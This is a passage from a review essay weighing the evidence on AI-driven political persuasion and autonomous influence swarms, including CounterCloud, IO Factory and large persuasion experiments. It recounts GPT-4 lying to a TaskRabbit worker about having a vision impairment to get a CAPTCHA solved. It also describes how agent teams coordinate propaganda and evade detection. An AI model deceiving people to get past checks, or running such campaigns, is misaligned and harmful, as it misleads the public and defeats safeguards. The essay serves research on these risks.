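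The well-known figure of 81.2 percent combines two changes, from a human persuader to GPT-4 and from no personal data to some. People often misread it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, gives it as the gain over a persuader without personal data. The effect of the data alone is the difference between the two GPT-4 rows. The original article reported that this difference was also statistically significant, but the calculation contained an error. The *Author Correction* (Salvi and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain from personal data at 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent, which is not significant at the usual threshold.

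Stating an effect in odds also makes it sound bigger than it is. Suppose 40 percent of people would exceed a certain level of agreement after debating GPT-4 without personal data. Raising the odds by 48.7 percent takes that share to about 50 percent, with an interval from 39 to 60 percent. The experiment is therefore compatible with a large benefit from personal data or none. It had only 150 debates with each version of GPT-4, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts had roughly 5,500 people reading messages fitted to them and 1,400 reading generic ones.

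After the correction the two studies hardly conflict, since neither found a reliable advantage from personal data. Their best estimates still point in different directions. One possible reason is that in a debate the model can choose its next argument in response to what the person has just said, which it can't do in a single message. Hackenburg and Margetts thought personalisation might help more in dialogue. Another is that the studies measured opinion differently. The single-message study averaged five questions on support for a policy, while the debate study used a single rating, taken after participants had argued for a side assigned at random. Arguing an assigned side tended to harden opinions in every group except the one that debated GPT-4 with access to personal data. The kind of data is a less likely reason, because both studies relied on demographics and politics.

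*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared customised messages and interactive exchanges with a generic message on controversial American issues, and found neither clearly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that personalisation had only a small effect in conversation.

The case for tailored messages comes mostly from research on personality. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) ran four studies of political adverts tailored to people's personalities and warned of a "manipulation machine" that could work without human input. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three more studies and found that such adverts kept a persuasive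 advantage even when a pop-up warned people about them. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who also work in this area, objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographics where richer psychological data might have worked.

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result did not rule out a benefit, but pointed out that political campaigns have demographic data and rarely psychological profiles. They added that their study measured attitude change directly in a large randomised experiment, unlike several of the studies that support the opposing view.

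An external memory changes this argument somewhat, because an operator whose accounts have talked with Ruth for months has notes of her own words about her problems, and doesn't need a personality test or a voter file. Neither side of the dispute tested data of that kind. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) comes a little closer. In its simulated dialogues, models scored much higher on persuasiveness when they had a client's full profile. However, another model gave the scores, and a model that favours visible personalisation may rate a dialogue as persuasive when a person would not. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, suggests that researchers ask which kind of personalisation works, and by how much, instead of whether it works.

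### Learning from what drew a response

A memory can also hold the results of earlier attempts. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* describes a general method, Reflexion, that does this without retraining the model. The model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which the software adds to the context window for the next attempt. *MERIT* (2026) applies a related idea to persuasion. Its memory records which strategies worked on a particular customer, how the customer negotiated and how trust developed. The developers tested the system on a dataset of motor insurance conversations with 60 personas, covering more than ten years of dealings with each. The system produced responses suited to each persona, but the test did not measure persuasion because the personas were not real people whose minds could be changed.

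A propagandist has difficulty judging whether a message persuaded anyone. An insurer finds out whether the customer renewed the policy, but a propaganda operator sees replies, likes and clicks. An account that learns from those will get better at drawing replies, which are not a reliable sign of persuasion because someone may write back at length out of anger.

One person also provides too little data to learn from. Suppose one approach gets a reply from 5 percent of readers and another from 6 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, an operator would have to try each approach on about 8,000 readers. A dozen exchanges with Ruth would reveal only very large differences in how she reacts. Pooling results across thousands of readers is more practical, and Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to run millions of small tests of this kind.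 But this is ordinary advertising research done faster, and it finds the wording that works on the average reader, so the operator is back to sending generic messages.

### Contact over days and weeks

Nearly all of this research measures a single encounter. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation, and it also noted a lack of studies over longer periods. Researchers have since run some longer experiments.

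In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a questionnaire, and a third group's started afresh each day. People noticed the personalisation, but it made little difference. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by and found it more useful, to about the same extent, so familiarity had an effect even without a memory.

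There were some hints that memory matters. Over the week, the number of personal details people revealed per conversation rose by about 0.25 a day in the group whose chatbot had a memory, compared with 0.16 in the group without personalisation. The memory group also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in a separate task at the end. Both results come from exploratory analyses without correction for the number of comparisons, so they may not hold up. If the first one does, it would help an operator, because each disclosure gives the chatbot more information to store about the person.

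*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a study of chatbots that seek a relationship with the user, also varied personalisation at random. Akbulut and colleagues report that access to earlier chats did not make the chatbot more appealing, but made people more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool. Neither study was designed to change participants' political views.

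The longest political experiment is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026). They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. Participants who already used another AI could bring over a document with their preferences, which the new assistant took into account. After four weeks of ordinary use, the assistant began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Another group used the unaltered assistant for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation with a separate chatbot.

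Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. For support for a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The subject never came up in conversation for 40 percent of the covert group. But lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, and their views shifted no further. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. People in the covert group were also a little more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it.

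This is evidence against the idea that a familiar assistant can gradually change a user's opinions through small, repeated remarks. It is weaker evidence about influence operations, because the assistant could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, while a persona in a political forum can argue openly all day. Velez and colleagues also gave every group the same personalisation features, so the experiment can't show what those features contributed.

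Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the claim that memory makes propaganda more persuasive over the long term. Such a test would have the same chatbot try to change two groups' political opinions for several months, erase its notes on one group after every session, and compare the groups' opinions at the end.

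## What other models and tools add

Even with a language model that has a good memory, people running an influence operation still have to choose the subject, post the text, answer replies and notice what went wrong. Premise (3) is that other models and tools can take over these steps, so that a campaign needs very few people. Researchers have shown this fairly convincingly for steps that consist of reading and writing, but most of their evidence comes from simulations in which accounts are free and the readers are also language models.

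### Agents, orchestrators and swarms

A single agent (a model run in a loop with tools) can do several jobs in turn, but developers often split the work among several models. In a propaganda system, one model might choose which news stories to respond to, another might draft the posts, a third might compare each draft with the persona's history, and a fourth might summarise the replies. An orchestrator, which can be a model or an ordinary program, assigns the tasks and decides what happens next.

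The models in such a system can all be copies of one model with different instructions. Splitting the work still helps, because each copy needs only the text for its own job in its context window, and because one copy can check drafts and reject bad ones before anyone outside the system sees them.

Large groups of automated accounts already existed as botnets, which in propaganda research usually means sets of accounts that repeat centrally written messages on a fixed schedule. In the malicious swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe, agents with lasting identities pursue a shared goal in varied wording. They also adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. If a social network started hiding posts with a certain hashtag, a botnet would keep posting it until somebody rewrote the script, whereas a swarm's agents would detect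 the drop in replies and change their wording.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into four levels by how much they do without human direction. At the lowest level, people use a model to write or translate messages. At the second, accounts have distinct personas, but people still largely direct them. At the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the highest, which the researchers consider speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. A website that publishes a thousand AI-written articles a day is still at the lowest level if a person decides what it publishes.

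A disinformation campaign involves much more than generating content, as the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Political Disinformation and AI* (2023). A social network may ask a new user for a phone number, and it may suspend the account a week later. An agent with the right tools can fill in a registration form, and Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that agents in several real campaigns opened networks of fake accounts by themselves. But a campaign still needs money for servers, phone numbers and adverts, and a new account has no followers.

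### Two demonstrations from 2023

The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4's autonomy in a setup where it could run code and delegate to copies of itself. OpenAI's system card lists some of the tasks, including setting up a language model on a new server and sending a phishing message to a chosen person. None of the listed tasks involved running a propaganda campaign.

One episode from the test does bear on fake accounts. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The episode suggests that a model could persuade a person to help with a step it could not do itself, though it is only one example.

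CounterCloud, a system that an anonymous engineer started building in April 2023, demonstrated automated propaganda. It collected articles and tweets from chosen sources, and a gatekeeper module selected the ones worth answering. ChatGPT then wrote a reply in one of several styles, sometimes with invented events, and the system published it under the name of a made-up journalist with a photograph and a biography. The engineer gave the system views to promote and views to oppose, and chose Russia against the United States as the test case because Russian state media supplied new articles to answer every few minutes.

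CounterCloud ran for three days without human intervention. The engineer then rebuilt it around an open-weight model, which took another two weeks because the instructions had to be rewritten. That version ran for two days with almost equally good results. According to the project's own figures, two people built CounterCloud in two months, and it cost less than $400 a month to run. It produced about 20 articles and 50 tweets a day and was convincing 90 percent of the time.

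Even if the full $400 a month went to the 600 articles, each would cost about 67 cents, far less than a writer would charge. The 90 percent figure is the developers' own judgment of the text. They had no readers to ask, because the website was password-protected and the system displayed its tweets there instead of posting them to Twitter. CounterCloud showed that software could go from choosing a story to finishing an article without a person's help, but it never had to keep an account open or attract readers.

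### Why long chains of steps used to fail

CounterCloud used a short chain of steps and started over with each article. An operation that runs for months has to get many dependent steps right, and small failure rates compound quickly. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, and one mistake spoils the result. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent.

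A second model can check each step. Let *p* be the chance that a step succeeds, *c* the share of failures that the checker catches, and *r* the chance that a retry succeeds. If the checker never rejects good work and allows one retry, the chance of getting through a step becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *r*.

If a step succeeds 90 percent of the time, a checker catches 80 percent of failures, and a retry is as good as the first attempt, the step's success rate rises to 97.2 percent. Ten such steps all succeed about 75 percent of the time, more than double the rate of about 35 percent without the checker.

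The improvement depends on the checker and the writer making different mistakes. If both are copies of the same model, they may both be wrong about, say, which party a politician belongs to. The checker will then approve the error, and if it rejects the draft for some other reason, the writer may repeat the error on its second try. The next table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks.

| Arrangement | Failures caught | Retries that succeed | One step | Ten steps |
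|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | – | – | 90% | 35% |
| Checker with independent errors | 80% | 90% | 97.2% | 75% |
| Checker that shares half its blind spots with the writer | 40% | 90% | 93.6% | 52% |
| The same, and the writer often repeats its error | 40% | 50% | 92% | 43% |

An influence operation can tolerate most failures of this kind. If a draft makes no sense, the system discards it and writes another at almost no cost. Errors that expose the operation matter more, such as an account posting its own instructions. If one post in a thousand contains such an error and nobody catches it, an operation that publishes a thousand posts a day has a 63 percent chance each day of publishing at least one.

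Models have also become much more reliable since 2023, which reduces the need for checkers. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes ten steps without help in 90 percent of attempts. The team that tested GPT-4's autonomy has since become METR, an independent organisation that measures the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

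A rough calculation connects this to the ten-step chain, if we assume for simplicity that a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. A model with a one-hour horizon then succeeds 90 percent of the time on steps that take a person about nine minutes, and a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds as often on steps of about four hours. A step in the chain that might once have been writing and filing a single post might now be building the website.

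METR's exact figures are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI performance falls substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. It gives no horizon for 99 percent reliability because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

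METR's tasks are also mostly software, which is only part of propaganda work. They resemble setting up websites, keeping records of personas and scheduling posts, but judging what will move an audience is closer to the work on which models still lag. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A campaign manager deciding what to say to voters next week also has no automatic way to check the answer.

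### Small models as writers and judges

The best models run on their developers' computers, where the developers can watch for abuse. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether a propaganda operator could do without them. He took four models small enough to run on a good personal computer, including one built into Google's Chrome browser, and gave each eight personas. Each persona had a political position and a manner of speaking (for example, "far right, aggressive, sarcastic"), an age, a gender, and an instruction to agree, disagree or take some other stance.

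The models wrote 11,520 replies to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In half the cases they answered the original post, and in the other half the comment that its author had found most convincing. Another language model, also running locally, scored the replies from 1 to 5 on how well their style, tone and political stance fitted the persona.

Each model's median score was between 4.1 and 4.3, and no model refused any request. The persona made more difference than the model. The models also became more extreme when they had to argue with a convincing comment. For the far-left and far-right personas, the judge counted 42 to 64 percent of replies to the original post as extreme, depending on the model, and 69 to 85 percent of replies to the comment.

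Olejnik concludes that small groups and even individuals can fully automate the production of influence content. His experiment supports this for writing and checking, but with the weakness described above. The judge, Qwen3, was also one of the four models that wrote the text. It showed no obvious bias towards its own replies, which received the lowest scores for fitting the persona. Running the judge again with its randomness turned off changed the scores by at most 0.06, which shows that they were consistent but not that they were correct. No person rated any of the text, and the study did not try to measure persuasion.

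The models also had trouble keeping to a requested length. Olejnik asked for replies of about 300 characters, but when the models answered the original post, only 3 to 25 percent of their replies were between 240 and 360 characters long. A working system therefore needs more than models that check other models, though an operator could correct the length with a few lines of ordinary code.

### Agents that know their teammates

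A system that can write good replies can't necessarily coordinate many accounts. In a botnet, a person plans the coordination in advance. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of this planning a group of agents needs. The study simulated a small social network of 50 agents running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3. Ten were operators with orders to promote a political candidate and a new hashtag. The other 40 stood in for ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election. Half of those 40 opposed the campaign's views.

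The researchers ran the simulation for 50 rounds under three conditions. In one, the operators knew only their goal. In another, they also knew which accounts belonged to their teammates. In the most organised condition, they met in a private channel every five rounds, reviewed how their posts had performed and made proposals. An orchestrator then ranked the proposals and returned the best five as a shared strategy.

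| Measure | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Meetings and orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity between operators' posts (ordinary users: 0.61 to 0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared (ordinary users: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
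| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The operators developed familiar tactics that no one had described to them. They boosted posts that were already doing well, repeated each other's phrases and praised each other in the comments. Orlando and colleagues emphasize how little the meetings added, and conclude that operators who know their teammates coordinate nearly as much as those who plan together. The first row supports this conclusion. Knowing the teammates accounted for about three fifths of the total gain in re-shares by ordinary users, and less than half of the gain in re-sharing overlap. An orchestrator was therefore still useful in this experiment, though a campaign could manage without one.

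The small scale makes coordination look easier than it would be on a larger network. When 10 of 50 accounts push the same hashtag, they come across each other constantly, and even the operators who knew nothing about their teammates made 82 percent of their re-shares from teammates' posts. On a network with millions of users, ten agents who did not know each other's names might never find each other. The researchers also ran each condition only three times and used a single model.

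As the operators became better organised, they did not reach a more varied audience or get more comments from ordinary users. Although each agent chose its own words, the agents' posts were far more alike than those of ordinary users. Agents with the same model and goal tend to say similar things, which is a problem for an operator because similarity between accounts is one of the signs that platforms look for.

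### A simulated campaign with a manager

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete attempt to simulate a whole campaign. Its standard simulation has 10,000 "civilians", each with a persona and a place in a network of followers. Half the runs add 1,000 operators and a manager (an orchestrator in the sense used here), which cannot post but sends the operators private guidance. The other runs have the same civilians and platform but no campaign, so the difference between the two sets of runs shows the campaign's effect.

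The campaign moves through ten phases. The operators first study the population, design narratives and set up accounts. They then post, share each other's material, join civilians' conversations and amplify what they have published. After a quieter phase in which the material circulates, the manager assesses progress and can send the campaign back to an earlier phase. One model, Gemma 4, does all the writing and planning and judges the results.

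Civilians hold a value from 0 to 10 on each topic, such as their trust in public institutions. When a civilian comes across a post, the judge rates it. If the post is relevant and the ratings meet the conditions that the researchers set, a fixed formula changes the value by

*p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *γ*,

upwards or downwards depending on what the post argues. Here *p* is how persuasive the judge finds the post, *τ* is the civilian's trust in its source, and *u* is a weight for that particular civilian. The factor *r* shrinks when the civilian sees the same post again, *λ* is a rate that the researchers set for each topic, and *γ* is the judge's confidence in its reading.

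Suppose a civilian with a trust of 6.0 sees a post attacking the courts for the first time, with *p* at 0.5, *τ* at 0.4, *u* at 1, *λ* at 0.1 and *γ* at 0.8. The civilian's trust falls by 0.016, to 5.984. Twenty different posts of the same kind would lower it by 0.32. If the researchers had chosen a *λ* twice as large, these drops would have been twice as large.

Over 13 matched pairs of runs, the campaigns moved all three target opinions in the intended direction. Trust in Russia rose by 0.130 more than without the campaign, and support for eating insects, a theme in real disinformation, rose by 0.132. Trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. All three differences are too consistent to be chance, but they are small, between about 1 and 3 percent of the scale, even though there was one operator for every ten civilians and about half the civilians had some recorded contact with one. On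 a real network with 50 million users, the same ratio would require five million fake accounts.

These figures don't measure how far people would move, as Olejnik and colleagues point out. A post that the judge finds irrelevant or too weak has no effect, and a formula sets how far a post that meets the conditions moves the civilian's opinion. The experiment therefore could not show whether the same post would move a real reader. It did show that the agents could write posts that met the conditions and get them in front of civilians, phase after phase. The software also ran with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators.

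On his blog, Olejnik describes the campaign as autonomous across its entire operating loop. Nobody intervened during a run, but the researchers had chosen the target opinions, laid out the ten phases and set the conditions for moving from one to the next. They also gave the manager reports on how civilians' opinions were changing, which a real operator would have to guess from likes and replies.

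### Simulated readers and real ones

Sceptics object that simulated users aren't people. A real voter may scroll past a post, ask friends about it or judge it from experience of the courts, while a language model playing a voter processes the post it is given without friends or experience to draw on. The model may re-share a post because users do so in its training text, and in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues a random draw also helped determine which actions an agent took. When the operators, the audience and the judge all run on the same model, the simulated audience may like the propaganda because it resembles the model's own output.

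Simulation is a reasonable way to study propaganda agents because nobody can ethically release a thousand of them on the public to see what happens, and researchers outside the big platforms rarely get the data to study real campaigns closely. In a simulation, they can follow a single post from the first draft to each reader, then repeat the run with one thing changed. Schroeder and colleagues argue that simulation may be the only reliable way to see how swarms of these agents behave, since defenders have no access to the ones that attackers might build. They want to use it to find weaknesses in detection systems before attackers exploit them with a real swarm.

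Both sides are right about different parts of the simulations. The operators are real language models doing the job an attacker would give them, so the experiments are decent evidence that agents can plan posts, divide up work and continue without supervision. The readers are only stand-ins for real people, and their faults carry over into the results about opinions, re-shares and hashtags. The simulations provide no evidence either way about steps outside the text, such as getting and keeping accounts. Every operator starts with a working account, and no moderator removes one in the reported runs of *IO Factory*.

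### The swarm forecast, claim by claim

Schroeder and colleagues wrote before most of these results were available, and said they would distinguish documented trends from projections. They argue that swarms differ from older propaganda based on five claims about what agents can do, some better supported than others.

| Claim | Shown so far | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Agents coordinate fluidly, with little central command | Ten agents did so in a simulation, and thousands worked under a manager in another | One operator running thousands of personas on a real platform, where they form norms and divide the work |
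| They map social networks and infiltrate vulnerable communities | Agents analysed a simulated population before posting | Agents choosing a real community and winning its trust |
| They imitate people well enough to escape detection | Short texts by recent models often pass as human | A whole group escaping detection; simulated agents sounded conspicuously alike |
| They improve by running huge numbers of small tests | A manager revised its guidance with the help of opinion data that real operators lack | Tests that make messages more persuasive, and not only more popular |
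| They stay in a community around the clock and slowly change it | Software can post day and night | Any lasting change in a community's views or culture |

They then describe several ways such a swarm could harm democracy, and call them conditional because much depends on how platforms rank and moderate posts. The most important is false consensus. If one operator controls a hundred accounts that recommend a candidate, a reader may mistake one person's wishes for the views of a hundred strangers. Agents posting in unrelated communities could also make a fringe opinion look widespread, which matters because people take account of what others around them seem to believe. Botnets are already used for this, but their repeated wording makes them easier to spot.

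Agents could also harass a journalist or politician with abuse that adapts to the target's replies and appears to come from many unconnected people, until the target leaves public life. If users suspect that most accounts are fake, they may retreat into private groups or listen only to people who are already famous. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that smaller groups and a return to established news outlets could do some good.

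*AI swarms and democracy* (Gollwitzer, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate items and can revise their ratings in a later round. Sixty-three experts from eight fields proposed threats, and 47 of them then rated the list. They considered 29 of 41 threats likely within two years. They rated false political narratives the most likely threat, and swayed elections the least likely but the most severe. These ratings are informed opinion about the near future, but they match the evidence in one respect, since producing false narratives is the part of a campaign that agents have shown they can do.

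Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are currently running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, in which models draft, translate and vary the messages, while people provide judgement, knowledge of local politics and the accounts. A known local commentator who posts a model's text under their own name brings an audience and a reputation that a new fake account doesn't have. Models also remain weaker in many African languages, so an operator in Mali may still need a local speaker to make the text convincing, although automatic moderation is often weaker in those languages too.

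## Whether conversation with a capable model changes minds

The simulated campaigns did not show whether real people would believe what the agents wrote. Premise (4) is that they would. Researchers can test this without running a campaign by asking people for an opinion, having a model argue with them, and asking again. Experiments of this kind have involved well over 100,000 people since 2024, and they consistently show that a conversation with a recent model can shift political opinions, at least for a while. The main dispute is whether people would have such conversations if nobody paid them to.

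### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement about a policy from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assign some of them to a treatment, such as a chat with a model that argues for the policy, and the others to a control group, which might chat about something non-political. Everyone then rates the statement again. If the treated group's average is now 58 and the control group's is 50, the effect is 8 percentage points.

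The control group is necessary because opinions shift for other reasons, such as that morning's news or answering the same question twice. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, but this no longer holds if more people drop out of one than the other. If everyone who found the chatbot irritating quit, those who stayed would look easy to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants left after assignment, somewhat unevenly across groups. The main results held when the researchers repeated their analysis assuming that none of these people had changed their minds.

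Studies report opinion change in different units, so their results are easy to misread. An average shift of 8 points on a scale could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. Other studies measure the share of people who support a policy, so 8 points means eight more supporters in every hundred people. Others use standard deviations, which compare the shift with the usual spread of opinion. In the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, the single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. This was about half a point on a five-point scale, or 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but the share of people who took the chatbot's side on a specific payment grew by 21 percentage points.

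### Size, training and instructions

The warnings of 2023 generally assumed that more capable models would be more persuasive. But developers can improve a model by making it larger or by changing how they train it after its initial training, and users can improve its output by giving it better instructions. If size mattered most for persuasion, only a few rich companies could build the most persuasive models. If later training or instructions mattered more, a small group could get much of the benefit from an open-weight model.

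In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how a language model's size affects the persuasiveness of its political messages. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues, and 25,982 American adults each read one of these messages, a message written by a person, or nothing. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, compares such messages to a social media post, an email or a short opinion article, so they are a good match for what most influence operations publish.

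A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. For a model with *N* billion parameters, the estimated effect was roughly

5.8 + 1.26 × ln(*N*/37.9),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling in size adds about 0.9 points, whatever the starting size. A model with 7 billion parameters would move opinion by 3.6 points and one with 70 billion by 6.5, but the next 2.9 points would take 700 billion. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, was not significantly more persuasive than a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. No model did significantly better than messages written by people.

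The researchers then tried to explain what advantage larger models had. They scored each message on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the intended side. After they accounted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference, and neither emotional language nor length predicted persuasion. The best models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected that even larger models would write single messages that were only slightly more persuasive.

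*Levers*, which Hackenburg also led, studied conversations between 19 models and 76,977 adults in Britain on 707 political issues. Each conversation ran for two to ten rounds of messages and lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how many percentage points each change to the system added to its effect, according to the published results.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 |
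| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, companies' own models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

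The successful training method used a second model, which had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This made a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models only to imitate earlier successful conversations had no reliable effect.

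*Levers* found an advantage for conversation, whereas Argyle and colleagues found interactive exchanges no clearly better than a generic message. *Levers* was far larger, so its estimate is more precise. The value of instructions is less certain. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same instruction to argue with facts. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 20.3 percent of people to its side, up from 17.4 percent without it, but GPT-5's share fell from 20.4 to 11.0 percent. An operator therefore cannot assume that a method that worked on an older model will work on a newer one.

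### More claims and more errors

In *Levers*, conversations with more checkable claims were usually more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. Storytelling was less persuasive than listing evidence, and appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply instructing the model to be persuasive.

The extra claims were also less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, as judged by another model whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that a system combining the most effective methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which nearly seven (30 percent)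 would be inaccurate, whereas the average system made 5.6, of which about one (16 percent) was inaccurate.

The falsehoods do not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers instructed a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but changed no more minds. A more likely explanation for the falsehoods is that a model runs short of good evidence when it has to produce a lot of it. An operator therefore doesn't need the model to lie, but also risks little by letting it make false claims to an audience that doesn't check them. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found almost no connection between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly people felt that it had lied to them.

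Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear association between persuasion and the use of explicit sources and numbers, but a strong one between persuasion and suggestions of concrete action, such as calling a representative. These suggestions may not have caused the persuasion, since a model may suggest action because the person already seems convinced. Still, the results suggest that models can also persuade people in ways other than piling up claims.

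### Voters in three countries

A national election is a harder test of persuasion, because many voters have already made up their minds. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment in which Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model before the 2024 presidential election. The model argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump over three rounds of messages, with instructions to stay polite and factual. Support for its candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and people who had opposed the candidate moved the most. The model was more persuasive when it talked about policies than when it talked about personality.

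Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that opposition voters' preferences moved by 10 points or more in many cases. A Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs also showed a double-digit effect. Voters are generally easier to persuade on subjects they know less about, which may explain why the shifts were smallest for the two American presidential candidates.

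Vargiu and Nai contrast these effects with political advertising, which realistically changes less than one percent of votes. The comparison is suggestive, but moving a candidate's rating from 30 to 33 usually doesn't change the vote. Fact-checks of the conversations also found that models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, in every country and with every model. A campaign of any political leaning could therefore spread errors even if its model was instructed to be truthful.

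### Models against paid and expert persuaders

This evidence shows uplift only if the model persuades people better than the humans an operator could hire. Earlier comparisons of models and humans gave conflicting results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* attributes most of the conflict to differences in context. Another problem was that the human persuaders often had no particular reason to try.

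In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success. In their main experiment, 1,242 people took part in a quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some answered alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers also earned money for correct answers.

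| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who answered alone got 70.2 percent of answers right and about 30 percent wrong. When Claude misled people, the share of wrong answers rose to about 45 percent, an increase twice as large as human persuaders achieved.

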